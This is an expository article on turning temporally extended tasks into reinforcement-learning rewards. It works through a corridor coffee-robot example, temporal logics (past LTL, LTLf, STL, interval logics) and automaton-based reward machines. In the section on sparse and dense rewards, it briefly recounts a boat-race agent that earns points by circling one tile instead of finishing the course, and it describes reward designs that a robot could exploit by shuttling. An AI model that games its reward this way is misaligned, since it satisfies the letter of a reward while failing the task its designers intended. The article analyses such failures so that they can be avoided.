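# Rewards for temporally extended behaviour in reinforcement learning

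## Reinforcement learning and what a per-state reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated building or the real world, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to discover over many attempts which ways of behaving bring the most reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to make robots walk, build the Go program AlphaGo and train large language models.

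Designers usually attach rewards to single moments, with a bonus for reaching the goal or a penalty for hitting a wall. But much of what people want from an agent involves more than one moment, such as fetching one object before another, staying in a place for three steps, or never returning to a place. These conditions are called temporally extended properties because they are true or false of a stretch of behaviour, not of a single state. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, can express many of them exactly, and a line of research turns its formulas into rewards.

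### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be deterministic, assigning one action to each state, or randomising, assigning a probability to each action in each state.

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build it from five parts:

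- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- r(s, a, s′), the reward for that step;
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1.

The agent starts out knowing neither p nor r and learns about them only by acting. Its aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come with the later ones scaled down:

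G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward k steps ahead is therefore multiplied by γ^(k−1). When γ is near 0, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it gives distant rewards more weight. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) ask why a maze robot shows no improvement when it earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot has no incentive to escape quickly, because an escape after ten thousand steps earns the same +1 as an escape after ten.

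"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) also depends only on the state, action and next state of the current step. This is called a per-state reward or Markov reward.

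### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. There is a coffee machine in cell 0, the robot's charger in cell 3 and an office in cell 6. The robot starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Its task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office. It picks up coffee by arriving at cell 0. When it arrives at cell 6 with coffee, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode (one run of the task) ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The charger is not used in this task, but it is used in others.

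Suppose the robot's policy is deterministic and depends only on the cell, so the robot always moves in the same direction at cell 3. If it goes right, it never reaches the coffee machine. If it goes left, it may reach the machine, but it can never cross cell 3 again on the way to the office. No such policy completes the task, because the correct move at cell 3 depends on whether the robot has already fetched the coffee, and the cell number does not include that information.

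A randomised policy can complete the task by luck. If the robot tosses a fair coin in cells 1 to 5 and turns back at either end, it needs an average of 27 steps to reach the coffee and another 36 to reach the office, 63 in all. Other odds change the average but never bring it close to the length of a direct trip. The direct route passes through cells 1, 2 and 3 twice, once leftwards and once rightwards. If the policy goes left in a cell with probability q, the chance of making both moves correctly there is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. The chance of making the correct moves in all three cells, and so of following the direct route, is therefore at most 1/64.

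The problem is trivial with one bit of memory that records whether the agent has the coffee. The agent goes left until it has the coffee, then goes right. It takes three steps to reach cell 0 and six more to reach cell 6. The reward of 1 arrives on the ninth step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is 0.9^8, about 0.43, which is the highest any policy can achieve. The fair-coin walk has an expected return of about 0.035.

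The corridor is a simplified version of the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a test environment used in much of this research. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use the gridworld with the same coffee task on a grid of 12 by 9 squares. In their worked example, the agent starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left, steps back, and then goes down two squares to the office. It is on its starting square twice, and has to go left the first time and down the second.

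People tend to describe a job as a series of milestones, and *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that history-dependent tasks are more the norm than the exception in practice.

### Why a better choice of numbers does not help

The reward has the same problem as the policy. The step from cell 5 to cell 6 is the same with or without coffee, so a per-state reward defined on the cells must be the same in both cases.

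This problem can't be solved by choosing two positive rewards, a for each arrival at the coffee machine and b for arriving at the office, which ends the episode. Suppose both are 1 and the discount is still 0.9. Going straight to the office earns 0.81, and fetching coffee and delivering it earns 0.81 + 0.43, or 1.24. But a robot that shuttles forever between cells 0 and 1 collects the coffee reward on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, and earns 4.26. Delivering the coffee earns more than shuttling only if a is below about an eighth of b, while the detour for coffee is worthwhile only if a exceeds nearly half of b. No pair of rewards meets both conditions. Rewarding only the first coffee would solve the problem, but whether a coffee is the first depends on what the robot did earlier.

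Every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In the corridor, no such policy delivers the coffee. So whatever per-state reward a designer puts on the cells and moves, some policy that never completes the task earns at least as much as any policy that does, provided that the rule for ending the episode also depends only on the cell. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a simpler errand, going to a place and coming back. The reward along the way depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, and a reward defined only on states and actions can't distinguish the two legs.

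Whether a per-state reward can describe the task depends on the choice of state. If the state is the pair of cell and coffee bit, which gives 14 states instead of 7, a reward of 1 for entering cell 6 with the bit on describes the task. A real robot might read the bit directly from a sensor in its gripper. Other tasks depend on history that the environment's current state doesn't show, such as whether the robot has ever entered cell 5 or how long it has been at the charger, so that history has to be recorded separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that keeps the needed memory and outputs the rewards. These rewards depend on history if the state is only the environment's state, but they are per-state if it also includes the machine's state.

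### Labels and traces

The coffee task can be stated without cell numbers, using only whether the robot is at the coffee machine, the office or the charger. These basic facts are called atomic propositions, and the labelling function gives the set of them that hold in each state. In the corridor, it assigns {coffee} to cell 0, {charger} to cell 3, {office} to cell 6 and the empty set to the rest. An MDP with a labelling function is called a labelled MDP. Definitions vary slightly. Parac and colleagues label whole steps (state, action, next state), while Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, label states and let a fact hold to a degree between 0 and 1.

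A trace is the sequence of states that a run produces, or the sequence of labels that goes with them. The best run in the corridor visits cells 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and its label trace is

{charger}, {}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {charger}, {}, {}, {office}.

"Coffee, and at some later point office" is true of this trace but false of one in which the robot visits the office first and ends at the coffee machine, although both traces contain the same two facts. Parac and colleagues therefore define the reward on histories instead of single steps, and they require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If cell 0 has no label, the traces don't record whether the robot completed the coffee task, and no formula over those labels can determine it.

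### Sparse and dense reward

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step and comes only at the end, after complete success. A dense reward is nonzero on most steps. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives one of each for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. The sparse reward is 5 near the goal, −2 for touching an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. The dense reward decreases as the arm gets farther from the goal and increases as it gets farther from the obstacles.

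Agents learn slowly from sparse rewards for two reasons. First, an agent receives no signal until it succeeds by chance, and Jothimurugan and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as the task gets more complex. Second, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit for a reward, a problem called credit assignment. For example, a robot that reaches the office with coffee after 63 random moves gets a single reward of 1 for the whole sequence, even though most of those moves were useless.

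Q-learning, a basic algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, shows how gradual this can be. It keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After every step, it shifts the estimate for that step towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Suppose the robot has its coffee bit and the table starts at zero. If the robot takes the direct route, the first delivery changes only the entry for moving right from cell 5 with coffee. The next direct run changes the entry for cell 4. The robot's first move gets no credit until the ninth direct run.

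When a task is specified as a logical formula that is either true or false, the agent often gets feedback only after satisfying the whole formula. Adalat and Belardinelli identify the resulting sparse reward and poor credit assignment as the main drawback of this true-or-false approach, which dominates the literature.

Dense rewards, by contrast, can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and lost a small amount for moving the wrong way round. It learned to go back and forth over the same tile instead of sailing the course. Sutton and Barto similarly advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. Potential-based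 shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy.

### Three ways to reward the task

Jothimurugan and colleagues observe that anyone writing a reward has to specify what the agent should accomplish and also shape the reward so that the agent can learn to do it. The main approaches to a task like the coffee errand divide these two jobs differently.

Designers usually write per-state rewards by hand. They choose which events to reward or penalize and by how much, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the rewards. For the coffee errand, they also have to notice that the state needs a coffee bit, and add it. The same numbers both specify the task and guide the agent's learning, so someone who reads only the numbers may find it hard to tell what the task was.

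A concept-based reward combines concepts, often as a weighted sum. Concepts are features of behaviour that a person can name and understand, such as "carrying coffee" or "close to the office". A concept such as "carrying coffee" supplies the missing memory, provided it is computed from more than the cell number. The designer still has to choose the weights carefully. If the robot receives more than 0.1 for every step on which it carries coffee and 1 for delivering it, then at a discount of 0.9 it gets a higher return by keeping the coffee for ever.

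The remaining approach is to reward the temporally extended property itself. The designer writes a condition on the trace, and a procedure turns it into a reward. For their robot arm, Li and colleagues wrote a formula that means "eventually reach the goal and stay there, and always keep clear of the obstacles", and derived the reward function from it automatically, without choosing any reward amounts. The specification then covers order and duration, so the designer doesn't have to encode them in the state. But Li and colleagues' reward is a score for the entire trajectory, so the agent receives it only at the end of the run.

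## Properties of sequences and intervals, and the logics that state them

The idea of rewarding temporally extended properties comes from research on planning, in which a program is given the MDP and computes a policy instead of learning one. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) noted that it is usually easy to find a state space in which a robot's movements are Markovian, but often harder to find one in which its rewards are. In their example, an office robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has requested it, perhaps within the last k steps. The state could record the request, like the coffee bit in the corridor, but keeping the enlarged state space small takes "considerable cleverness". They proposed that the designer write the behaviour as a formula in a temporal logic and have an algorithm determine what the state must record.

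### Formulas about the past

Bacchus and colleagues chose formulas about the past, because in most settings an agent should earn a reward for what has actually happened. Their language is past LTL, a backward-looking version of linear temporal logic. A formula is true or false of a history, which consists of steps 0 to n, with n as the present:

- A basic fact, such as office, is true if it holds at step n.
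- Y φ ("previously φ") is true if n is greater than 0 and φ was true at step n − 1.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true if ψ was true at some step i, which may be the present, and φ has been true at every step after i up to and including n.

The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings. The abbreviation O φ ("once φ") means that φ is true now or was true at an earlier step, and H φ means that φ has been true at every step so far.

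The designer lists formulas and assigns each a reward. At every step, the agent receives the rewards for all the formulas that are true at that step.

Even a goal as simple as reaching the office has several versions. Suppose the corridor robot goes straight to the office without coffee, arrives at step 3, steps back into cell 5 and returns to the office at step 5. The formula "office" gives a reward at steps 3 and 5. "O office" gives a reward at every step from step 3 onward. "office ∧ ¬Y O office" gives a reward only at step 3, because it requires that the robot was never in the office before.

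The formula "served ∧ O request" rewards every cup that the robot serves after the first request, so a robot that serves ten cups in reply to one request earns ten rewards. Bacchus and colleagues therefore also give a stricter formula, "served ∧ Y(¬served S request)", which rewards only the first cup after each request. They reward speed by adding the rewards from several formulas. If these are r₁ for serving one step after the request, r₂ for serving within two steps and r₃ for serving within three, the robot earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃ for serving after one step, r₂ + r₃ after two and r₃ after three.

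The stricter form also defines a delivery in the corridor as "office ∧ Y(¬office S coffee)", which is true when the robot is in the office for the first time since it was last at the coffee machine. The designer therefore needs no label for carrying coffee.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, looks forwards. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking that computer programs behave correctly. Its formulas consist of basic facts, the connectives and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". At step i of an infinite trace:

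- X φ ("next φ") is true if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true at some step j, with j at least i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

Other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, so φ has to be true now or at some later step. G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ, so φ has to be true now and at every later step. The weak until, φ W ψ, is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ stays true forever. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

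LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite traces, which suits episodic tasks. "Eventually" means at or before the last step, and "always" means up to the last step. X φ also requires that there is a next step. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi) also defines a weak next, N φ, which is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The formula "last", short for N false, is therefore true only on the final step.

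The errand from the corridor, coffee and then office, becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office).

F includes the present, so if one cell had both the coffee machine and the office, a single visit would satisfy the formula. Writing the second part as X F office would rule that out.

For tasks that involve the charger, the robot needs one more action, waiting in its cell for a step. Staying at the charger for three consecutive steps becomes

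F(charger ∧ X(charger ∧ X charger)).

This counts steps of the trace, not waits. The robot's starting position at the charger is the first of the three steps, so two waits complete the task. A designer who wants three waits needs one more X.

The third task is to return to the charger within five steps of every delivery. The episode can no longer end at the delivery, so suppose that it runs for 100 steps. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, abbreviate "within the next k steps" as a chain of alternatives, X φ ∨ XX φ and so on up to k nested nexts. With F≤5 for the chain of five, the task is

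G(coffee → (¬office W (office ∧ F≤5 charger))).

The formula requires that after every visit to the coffee machine, the robot either never enters the office or returns to the charger within five steps of first arriving at the office. Because a delivery depends on the past, a forward-looking formula has to start from the earlier event, the visit to the coffee machine. The task is feasible because the charger is three steps from the office.

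In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) prefer forward-looking formulas, which are more common in program verification and, they expect, more intuitive. They write "every coffee request from person p will eventually be served" as G(requestₚ → F coffeeₚ). Past LTL and LTLf express exactly the same properties of finite traces, so choosing between them does not affect what a designer can specify.

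### Signal temporal logic

LTL uses true-or-false facts and discrete time steps. Both can be awkward for a physical robot, whose distances and speeds are real numbers and whose deadlines are in seconds. Signal temporal logic, or STL, replaces the basic facts with inequalities over signals, which are real-valued functions of time, and gives each temporal operator a time window. F₀₋₅ φ is true at time t if φ is true at some time from t to t + 5, and G₀₋₅ φ is true if φ is true at every time in that window. φ U₀₋₅ ψ is true if ψ is true at some time in the window and φ is true until then.

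Let x be the robot's cell number, and let h be a signal from the gripper that equals 1 from the pickup up to and including the step of the delivery. With time in steps, the corridor tasks become

F₀₋₅(x < 0.5 ∧ F₀₋₁₀(x > 5.5)),

F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₂(|x − 3| < 0.5),

G₀₋₁₀₀((x > 5.5 ∧ h > 0.5) → F₀₋₅(|x − 3| < 0.5)).

The first formula now requires the agent to get coffee within five steps and reach the office within ten steps after that. In the second, the window from 0 to 2 covers three steps of a discrete trace but two units of continuous time. LTLf can express such deadlines with nested next operators, but a five-minute deadline for a robot that takes ten readings a second would need 3,000 of them.

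A single formula can contain several overlapping time windows. *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers formulas that require one condition to hold throughout one window and another to hold at some time in a second, partly overlapping window. STL can also measure how strongly a trace satisfies a formula, but in its basic semantics a formula is either true or false, as in LTL.

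### True at every instant, or true of the whole

"The robot was at the charger from step 2 to step 4" is true because the robot was there at steps 2, 3 and 4. So the robot was also there from step 2 to step 3. *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (Allen, 1983) uses this as a rule of inference: a condition that holds during an interval also holds during any interval inside it. Later work calls this the homogeneity assumption. Such conditions are easy to handle in LTL because they only require a check at each step.

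Other properties belong to an interval as a whole. On the best run of the coffee errand, the robot is at the charger at steps 0 and 6, so "exactly two visits to the charger" is true of the interval from step 0 to step 9 but false of the interval from step 1 to step 9, which contains only one visit. Average speed is another such property. If the robot carries its coffee from cell 0 to cell 6 and waits for two steps on the way, it covers six cells in eight steps, an average of 0.75 cells per step, although its speed at each step is either 0 or 1.

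LTLf can express exactly two visits, but the formula is clumsy:

¬charger U (charger ∧ X(¬charger U (charger ∧ N G ¬charger))).

Each further visit adds another layer to the formula, which also counts each step of waiting at the charger as a separate visit. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that past LTL can't require an even number of steps that all satisfy some fact p, and the same limit applies to LTLf. Brafman and colleagues use a stronger logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Regular expressions allow repetition, which makes even counts easy to express and shortens formulas that LTLf can already express. In one of their examples, a doctor should repeatedly check a patient (a) and update the record (b), and should upload the records (c) from time to time and always at the end. The LDLf pattern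 is ((a; b)∗; c)∗, where ∗ means any number of repetitions. LTLf needs five separate conditions to state the same rule.

Regular expressions also cannot express every property. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right, which needs a counter with no upper bound. An average speed of at least 0.75 is just as hard in general, because it requires at least three moves for every wait over a run of any length. In the corridor, though, the numbers of left and right moves are equal exactly when the robot is back in cell 3, which the state already shows. A designer can similarly give the robot an odometer and a clock, compute the average outside the logic and supply the result as a label. This keeps the formula short but moves the difficult computation into the program that produces the label.

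### Interval logics

In interval logics, formulas describe intervals rather than single moments. Allen argued for this with the example of switching on a light. The light is off during one interval and on during the next. If both intervals include their endpoints, the light is both on and off at the moment of switching, and if neither does, it is neither on nor off. Giving each interval only one of its endpoints solves the problem, but he considered this artificial. The problem doesn't arise in a trace made of separate steps, so his other argument matters more for reinforcement learning. He pointed out that people mostly say when something happened by relating it to other events, as in "we found the letter while John was away".

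James Allen identified thirteen relations between two intervals. One interval can be before another, meet it, overlap it, start it, finish it or be during it. Each of these six has an inverse, and the thirteenth is equality. Exactly one holds between any two intervals of nonzero length. Allen's program stores the possible relations between each pair of intervals and uses them to narrow down the relations between other pairs. For instance, if i is during j and j is before k, then i is before k.

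Halpern and Shoham (1986), in *A Propositional Model Logic of Time Intervals*, turned this into a logic, which they presented as a generalisation of temporal logics about points. It has one operator for each of Allen's relations except equality. Della Monica, Goranko and colleagues, in *Interval Temporal Logics*, give the definitions. A formula is true or false of an interval from a to b, and each operator looks for another interval, from c to d, of which φ is true:

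| Operator | Position of the other interval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨A⟩ φ | begins where this one ends | c = b |
| ⟨L⟩ φ | begins after this one ends | c > b |
| ⟨B⟩ φ | is a beginning of this one | c = a and d < b |
| ⟨E⟩ φ | is an ending of this one | c > a and d = b |
| ⟨D⟩ φ | lies strictly inside this one | c > a and d < b |
| ⟨O⟩ φ | begins inside this one and ends later | a < c < b < d |

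Six more operators express the inverse relations. The labelling function now assigns basic facts to intervals instead of states. A label such as "trip" can be true of the stretch from the coffee machine to the office without being true of any part of it. If "long stay" is true of every stay of at least three steps at the charger, then "trip → ⟨D⟩ long stay" means that the trip includes such a stay.

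Della Monica and colleagues give the example of a safety rule for traffic lights. Whenever the light is green on one road, the light on the crossing road must be red for an interval that begins earlier and ends later. In an interval logic, this is a single relation between a green interval and a red one, while LTL needs separate conditions for the green period, the step before it and the step after it.

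How much an interval logic can express beyond LTL depends on what its labels mean. *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2017) compares interval and point logics under the homogeneity assumption, by which a fact is true of an interval only if it is true at every step. When formulas describe single traces, Halpern and Shoham's interval logic can express the same properties as LTL under this assumption, although its formulas can be exponentially shorter. It can express more than LTL only with labels that describe the interval as a whole, such as its average speed.

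No published method appears to turn Allen's relations or Halpern and Shoham's logic into rewards for reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an interval temporal logic with an operator for durations, but uses LTL for its own objectives. Recent work on rewards has extended other formalisms, such as first-order temporal logic in *Do It for HER* (2026) and STL in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

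The closest related work is *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), which uses a discrete duration calculus. This logic has one term for the length of an interval and another for the number of steps in it at which a fact holds, so "exactly two visits to the charger" becomes "scount charger = 2". The paper uses its formulas to produce shields rather than rewards. A shield corrects a system's actions while it runs.

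One possible reason for the gap is that interval logics have a reputation for being intractable. Halpern and Shoham proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula of their logic is true in every model, and Della Monica and colleagues report that this discouraged practical use for a long time. Computing a reward, however, only requires checking a formula against one trace. The ten steps of the best coffee run contain 55 intervals, counting single steps, and a program can check them all. So the undecidability result does not by itself rule out an interval-based reward.

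### Segments as ticks of a slower clock

De Giacomo and colleagues bring segments of behaviour into LTLf in another way. They add a clock that ticks only when the history so far meets a chosen condition. The reward formula applies to the trace formed by the steps on which the clock ticks, and the agent can receive this reward only on those steps.

In the corridor, the clock could tick whenever the robot is at the coffee machine, the charger or the office. The best run then shrinks from ten steps to four:

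{charger}, {coffee}, {charger}, {office}.

On this trace, "next" means "at the next landmark", so F(coffee ∧ X(charger ∧ X office)) describes the route from the coffee machine past the charger to the office. The same formula is false on the original trace, because the step after the coffee machine has no label. Without the clock, the designer would have to replace each "next" with an "until" that skips the unlabelled cells.

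The condition can also describe a whole segment. A clock that ticks when the last three steps were all at the charger has the condition

F(charger ∧ X(charger ∧ X(charger ∧ last))),

which applies to the history up to the present step. A stay of five steps makes this clock tick three times, on its third, fourth and fifth steps. A designer who wants one tick per stay therefore has to specify where the stay begins as well. The slower trace also keeps only the labels of the step on which the clock ticks. It contains no summary of the segment, such as its average speed, unless the designer adds one as a label.

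De Giacomo and colleagues prove that every LTLf formula with an LTLf clock has an equivalent formula without one, so the clock does not let LTLf express anything new. It can still be very convenient, because the translation they describe can increase the size of the formula exponentially four times over. They call this translation very impractical and instead turn the clock and the reward into finite-state machines, then combine them.

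### Hard cases

On an infinite trace, "eventually office" can never fail after a finite number of steps, because the robot might still arrive. In LTLf, it is false if the episode ends before the robot arrives. If an episode stops after eight steps of the nine-step coffee run, F(coffee ∧ F office) is false, just as it is for a robot that never moved. Some combinations of operators also change meaning on finite traces. In LTL, GF charger means that the robot is at the charger infinitely often, while FG charger means that from some point on it never leaves. In LTLf, both mean only that the robot is at the charger on the last step.

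The designer also has to decide when to check the formula. Brafman and colleagues normally check it after every step, treating the history so far as a complete trace. F office then gives a reward on the first arrival and on every step after it. They also describe a version that rewards only the complete episode, and the best behaviour can differ between the two. Suppose one formula requires the robot to be at the coffee machine on the last step, and another requires it to be in the office. A robot rewarded after every step can collect both rewards by travelling back and forth, but a robot rewarded only at the end of the episode can collect at most one.

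Thiébaux and colleagues write the timing of the reward into the formula with the symbol $, which means "the reward is received now". Brafman and colleagues object that many formulas in the resulting language do not correspond to any reasonable reward.

Any formula of the form "next φ" is false on the last step, so "not next at the charger" is true there and "next not at the charger" is false, although the two are equivalent in LTL. Similarly, any formula of the form "previously φ" is false at step 0. If the robot starts in the office, "office ∧ ¬Y O office" rewards it immediately, but "office ∧ Y H ¬office", which looks like the same condition, does not.

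The weak next avoids some of these failures but causes others. With N in place of X, the task of staying at the charger becomes F(charger ∧ N(charger ∧ N charger)). Any run that ends at the charger satisfies this, even if the robot has only just arrived, so the task needs the ordinary next. For the rule about returning after a delivery, the designer has to decide whether the end of the episode should cancel the obligation. Suppose the robot delivers coffee at step 98 of a 100-step episode, with two steps left and the charger three steps away. The robot then breaks the rule under the ordinary next but not under the weak next.

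A conditional can also be true because its trigger never occurs. "If φ then ψ" means the same as "not φ, or ψ", so it is true whenever φ is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A robot that waits at the charger for the whole episode satisfies

G(coffee → (¬office W (office ∧ F≤5 charger)))

perfectly, because it never visits the coffee machine. So does a robot that fetches coffee and never takes it to the office, because the weak until doesn't require an arrival.

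Vacuous truth is harmless when the agent has no control over the trigger. In G(requestₚ → F coffeeₚ), the person makes the request, and a robot that receives no requests has done nothing wrong. But the corridor robot decides whether to fetch coffee, so if its only reward comes from a formula triggered by fetching coffee, it has no reason to deliver any. Adding the original errand, F(coffee ∧ F office), as a second requirement gives the robot a reason to make the first delivery, but not later ones.

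The designer can instead reward each return as it happens, using a formula about the past like those of Bacchus and colleagues. If "delivery" stands for office ∧ Y(¬office S coffee), the formula "charger ∧ a delivery within the last five steps" gives no reward to a robot that never delivers. However, it rewards the robot three times if it goes straight back to the charger and waits there for two steps. Adding the condition Y(¬charger S delivery) limits the reward to the first step at the charger. Even then, a robot that delivers coffee and fails to return only misses a reward, whereas under the original rule it violates the specification.

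## From a formula to a reward: automata and reward machines

A formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step. To provide one, Brafman and colleagues translate the LTLf formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, and attach the reward to the combined state. The result is an ordinary MDP with a per-state reward, so standard algorithms work on it unchanged.

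### The automaton

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a trace one label at a time and is always in exactly one of a finite number of states. It has a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and label, and a set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last label. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Formulas over infinite traces need other kinds of automata.

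A technique called progression shows where the states come from. After each step, it rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the trace. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, used it to split tasks into subtasks that an agent could learn at the same time. If φ′ stands for the rewritten form of φ, the main rules are:

- A basic fact becomes "true" if the current label contains it and "false" otherwise.
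- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Since F φ is short for true U φ, it becomes φ′ ∨ F φ. The errand in the corridor is F(coffee ∧ F office). At any cell other than the coffee machine, "coffee" becomes false and the formula stays as it was. At the coffee machine, it becomes

F office ∨ F(coffee ∧ F office).

This simplifies to F office, because any trace that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first. When the robot then reaches the office, F office becomes true. Only three formulas can occur, so the automaton has three states: No coffee, Coffee and Delivered. A state is accepting if its remaining formula is true when there is nothing left to read, so only Delivered is accepting.

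The table gives the next state and the reward for each label that occurs in the corridor. The robot earns 1 for reaching Delivered, and the episode then ends.

| Current state | {} or {charger} | {coffee} | {office} |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | No coffee, 0 | Coffee, 0 | No coffee, 0 |
| Coffee | Coffee, 0 | Coffee, 0 | Delivered, 1 |
| Delivered | episode over | episode over | episode over |

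The automaton first reads the label of the starting cell and then the label of each cell that the robot enters. On the best run, this gives:

| Step | Cell | Label | State after reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | {charger} | No coffee | – |
| 1 | 2 | {} | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | {} | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | {coffee} | Coffee | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | {} | Coffee | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | {} | Coffee | 0 |
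| 6 | 3 | {charger} | Coffee | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | {} | Coffee | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | {} | Coffee | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | {office} | Delivered | 1 |

If the robot goes straight to the office instead, the automaton is still in No coffee when it arrives, and the reward is 0.

### The product with the environment

A state of the product process is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves to the state that its transition function δ gives for the new label L(s′):

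p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is 1 if u′ is Delivered and u is not, and 0 otherwise. It therefore depends only on the current step of the product.

The corridor has 7 cells and the automaton has 3 states, which makes 21 pairs. Only 13 of them can occur. For example, the robot can't be in cell 0 without having reached the coffee machine. Cell 3 now appears in two pairs, so a deterministic policy can go left there without coffee and right with it.

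Brafman and colleagues prove that the product gives every run the same rewards as the original formula. An earlier theorem of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove then implies that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task. To follow this policy, the robot has to run the automaton while it acts.

The designer still has to decide when to give the reward. Under Brafman and colleagues' usual rule, the robot would keep earning 1 at every step after the delivery if the episode continued. In their 2018 paper on LTL, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the reward only when the formula first becomes true. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, instead adds to the formula the condition that once the robot has had coffee, it may be in the office only at the last step of the trace.

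*LANTERN* (2026) describes two common designs, one that rewards only acceptance and one that also rewards other changes of automaton state. In the corridor, the second design could give reward *a* for the change from No coffee to Coffee and reward *b* for the delivery. The automaton never returns to No coffee, so the robot can't collect *a* repeatedly by shuttling between cells 0 and 1. Any positive *a* and *b* make the nine-step errand the best behaviour, which no pair of rewards on the cells alone could do. In a building with several coffee machines, however, a large value of *a* could draw the robot to the nearest machine even if another is better placed for the delivery.

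### Why the automaton's state is the right memory

If two histories end in the same cell and every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either, the agent has no reason to distinguish them. If some continuation earns different rewards, any memory that predicts the reward correctly has to distinguish them. The smallest DFA for a formula has exactly one state for each group of histories that the agent doesn't need to distinguish, and a standard minimisation algorithm finds this DFA.

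A robot in the corridor that has visited the office without coffee would earn the same rewards for the same future moves as one that has never been there, so both histories lead to the state No coffee. A robot that has visited the coffee machine needs a different state, because its next visit to the office earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. The automaton doesn't record how often the robot has crossed the corridor or how much time has passed, because neither affects the reward for this formula.

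When there are several reward formulas, Brafman and colleagues run one automaton for each and add the rewards. They prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined memory is also as small as it can be while keeping the formulas' rewards separate. A designer can therefore add a formula later without rebuilding the other automata. However, the memory is minimal only with respect to the formulas. If the environment's state already includes a gripper sensor that detects the cup, the distinction between No coffee and Coffee is redundant.

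### How the automaton grows

The three-step stay at the charger, F(charger ∧ X(charger ∧ X charger)), has an automaton that counts consecutive steps at the charger:

| Current count | Label contains charger | Any other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Done | 0 |
| Done | Done | Done |

The number of waits the robot needs depends on whether the labels belong to states or to steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues label steps, so their machines read nothing before the first action, and the same table would require three waits instead of two.

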